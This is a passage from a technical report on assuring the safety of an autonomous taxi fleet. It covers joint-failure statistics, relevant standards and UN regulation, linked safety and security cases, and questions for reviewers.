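The original claim of one joint failure per 1,000,000 demands, with one demand per 100 hours, equals 10⁻⁸ joint failures per hour. Supporting it takes about 3 × 10⁸ hours without a joint failure. The 800 taxis drive a total of 2.9 million hours a year, so they would need about 103 years. A single joint failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 162 years.

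The new claim of 1 in 10,000 demands is equivalent to 10⁻⁶ per hour. Demonstrating it takes 3 million hours without a joint failure, or about a year of fleet operation. A fleet that meets the claim could still fail this test. With the earlier β of 0.05, the true rate is 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, about half the claimed limit, and the fleet would have only a 22% chance of passing. The developer should decide in advance how to treat one or two failures, or it will be tempted to explain them away.

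The calculation also assumes that the taxi and its surroundings stay the same. If the company releases new software four times a year, each version gets about 730,000 hours of driving. With no joint failures, that supports a limit of only about 1 in 2,400 demands. The company can count hours from an older version only if it can show that the update did not change which demands each channel fails on, which is difficult for a retrained neural network. A year without a major blackout also provides almost no evidence about blackouts, however many hours the fleet drives.

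Mileage is more useful for testing the parts of the argument. The fleet meets 3,000 demands in about five weeks. If one channel handles all of them correctly, that is enough to support a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for that channel. The developer should also record near misses in which one channel failed and the other worked, because these are far more common than joint failures and show which conditions are hard for each channel.

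### What the standards and rules require

No single standard covers the whole argument. UL 4600 covers safety cases for autonomous products, ISO 26262 covers faults in vehicle electronics, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers vehicle cyber security. PAS 11281 is a British code of practice on how security affects safety in connected vehicles. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out York's method. The newest rules are the UN's on automated driving, which require manufacturers to have audited safety management systems that cover a driving system's full life cycle (UN News, 2026).

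| Document | Dependence between failures | Security |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600, third edition, 2023 | The safety case has to address redundancy and common causes | Requires a security plan but leaves the methods to other standards |
| ISO 26262, second edition, 2018 | Dependent failure analysis covers common causes and cascades | Requires communication between safety and security staff |
| ISO/SAE 21434, 2021 | Traces the paths an attack could take, without a separate analysis of dependent failures | Sets out a full method for assessing threats, with safety as one kind of damage |
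| PAS 11281, 2018 | Considers vehicles, suppliers and infrastructure together | Recommends ways to manage security risks that could compromise safety |
| SACE, version 1.1, 2026 | Assumes that a separate baseline process looks for common causes | Devotes none of its eight stages to security |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, original text | Lists redundancy and diversity as possible design measures | Refers cyber threats to a separate analysis under UN Regulation 155 |
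| UN Regulation 185, 2026 | Relies mainly on the manufacturer's safety case and management | Requires cyber security and software-update capabilities |

Dependent failure analysis in ISO 26262 is the closest match to the dependency search described earlier. Engineers look for what couples two parts, such as a shared power supply, the same input data or identical components, and then show that the parts are independent enough for their purpose. The analysis is qualitative, so it does not produce a value of β. It also covers only malfunctions, whereas fog can blind a working camera. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such performance limits. A developer who assigns the two standards to different teams could miss a combination of fog and a failed computer.

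ISO/SAE 21434 allows engineers to rate an attack as less feasible if the attacker has only a narrow window of opportunity. This is reasonable for estimating how hard it is to gain access, but it could mislead them about timed attacks, because an attacker who already has access may need only a few seconds. Engineers should rate access and timing separately.

Hawkins and colleagues call for diversity as well as redundancy. They also recommend that a monitor be independent of the components it checks, but allow it to use the same inputs. If the taxi's monitor used the driving system's camera images, it would share every failure caused by a dirty lens. SACE covers activities before deployment and focuses on one autonomous system, so developers still need other methods for fleet-wide failures and for changes after deployment.

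The UN rules consist of a binding regulation (number 185) for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, and a non-binding template for a wider group that includes the United States and China. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that both require manufacturers to show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. That comparison works for a single vehicle but doesn't cover simultaneous failures across a fleet, because human drivers have no common update server and do not all stop at once. A fleet could match a careful driver on every ordinary journey and still block a city's roads during a blackout. The safety case therefore needs a separate limit on how many vehicles may fail together.

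A paper indexed by GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks UN work on vehicle rules, describes the drafts as relying more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. An assessor can therefore question a developer about joint failures even though no set test covers them. But two assessors could demand very different evidence.

In May 2026, GlobalAutoRegs listed remote assistance and connectivity among the topics that the first version of the regulation does not address. GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* counts 19 references to remote functions in the regulation, which defines only one such function, remote termination, a command that disables automated driving. In October 2026, the UK suggested that new requirements might cover what a vehicle does when expected remote support is missing. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the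 group responsible for the second phase has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts. A developer cannot wait for those drafts before testing how a fleet behaves without its remote staff.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of it on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. The United States would have to use its own rulemaking process to adopt any of the template. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) invited comments on the draft. The agency is separately updating its voluntary guidance and may add chapters on safety cases and remote assistance. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), China told the UN working party that its national rules build on the template but add more detailed provisions.

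None of the documents in the table prescribes a standard test that combines an attack with a physical fault or cuts off a whole fleet, so a developer could comply with all of them and still have no evidence for the taxi's fourth sub-claim. Incident reporting may improve sooner. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal for manufacturers to report any cyber threat they identify against a safety-relevant control computer. The earlier wording covered only computers that were already compromised. Such reports would give other developers a reason to review their own safety cases before an attack succeeds.

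### One combined case or two linked cases

A developer can combine safety and security in one case or keep two linked cases. A combined case makes it easier to see that one attack could cause several failures, as in the quarry argument. It also makes each team less likely to assume that the other has dealt with a problem. Johnson and Kelly acknowledge the danger that, if the teams work apart, their models will diverge and conflicts will come to light late, when changing the design costs more.

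Johnson and Kelly favour separate safety and security cases, partly for practical reasons. Security teams are often much smaller than safety teams, so their members cannot attend every meeting for a joint analysis. People trained in one field may also be overconfident about the other. And a single measure of risk for both would discard too much information about uncertainty. Johnson and Kelly propose common principles so that the two arguments have a similar structure. For example, each team has to define its requirements, preserve their intent as the design becomes more detailed, and show that the finished system meets them. Their framework was a proposal, so it is not evidence that linked cases work better in practice.

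Two linked cases are the better choice for the taxi. The company may need to change its security case within hours of discovering a flaw, while the braking evidence stays valid for months. The security case also contains details that would help an attacker, so fewer people should see it. But the argument about joint failures should appear only once, have one named owner and be approved by both teams. It would include the dependency table, the attacker assumption and the five sub-claims.

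The links between safety and security claims have to be specific enough that people can tell when one no longer holds. "The security team has addressed cyber risks" is too vague to use in a safety argument. A useful link might be "nobody who controls the update server can change both channels before the company has tested one of them". If an emergency patch goes to both channels at once, that statement becomes false and the safety team knows which claim to reopen. The company can test the links by withdrawing a security claim in an exercise and timing the safety team's search for every claim that relied on it.

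A small company with one product and one engineering team might reasonably choose a combined case, since it has no separate departments to coordinate. The EU rules fit linked cases better because they refer cyber threats to a separate analysis but require the departments responsible for safety and cyber security to communicate effectively. Under either arrangement, a reviewer needs access to both the safety and security arguments, even if the public sees only a summary.

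### Questions for a reviewer

Hawkins and colleagues suggest that design reviewers for high-risk systems may need to come from a different organisation. Outsiders are less likely to share the developer's assumptions, but they still need a method. The list of argument errors by Gohar and colleagues can help, although it draws on only six safety arguments from ten papers. Some of these errors are easy to recognise in claims about joint failure. One is assuming that what is true of the parts is true of the whole, as in "Each channel meets its target, so the taxi does." Another is treating a lack of evidence as proof, as in "The channels have never failed together."

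Two suppliers can buy the same chip, use the same software library or train on the same public images, so channels from different suppliers are not necessarily independent, though developers often argue that they are. The reviewer should ask for a list of what each supplier uses and for the results of testing each channel on the inputs that made the other fail.

A weak answer is not always a reason to reject the case. If the outage drill involved only 300 taxis, for example, the reviewer could approve a fleet of 300 and require another drill before the fleet grows. The table lists the main questions and some signs of a weak answer.

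| Question | Sign of a weak answer |
|---|---|
| What do the channels share, including through their suppliers? | "They come from different suppliers" |
| On which demands does each channel fail? | Only an average failure rate for each |
| Where does the value of β come from? | A checklist score or a figure for nuclear pumps, presented as a measurement |
| What can the assumed attacker reach, and when can they act? | "A sophisticated attacker", or attacks only at random moments |
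| What becomes possible when staff follow the procedure after a fault? | The analysis ends when the taxi stops |
| Which faults did engineers test together, and at which moments? | The taxi passed a separate test for each fault |
| Do the alarm figures include power cuts and bad weather? | False-alarm rates from ordinary days |
| How many vehicles did the last outage drill represent? | Fewer than the company now operates |
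| What happens if the network and the remote staff are both unavailable? | A second office that uses the same network |
| How many hours support the claim, and on which software version? | Total mileage across every version |
| Which changes reopen the case, and who finds out about them? | An annual review and nothing else |
| Who owns the claims that involve both safety and security? | Each team names the other |
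| Which defeaters remain open? | "None" |
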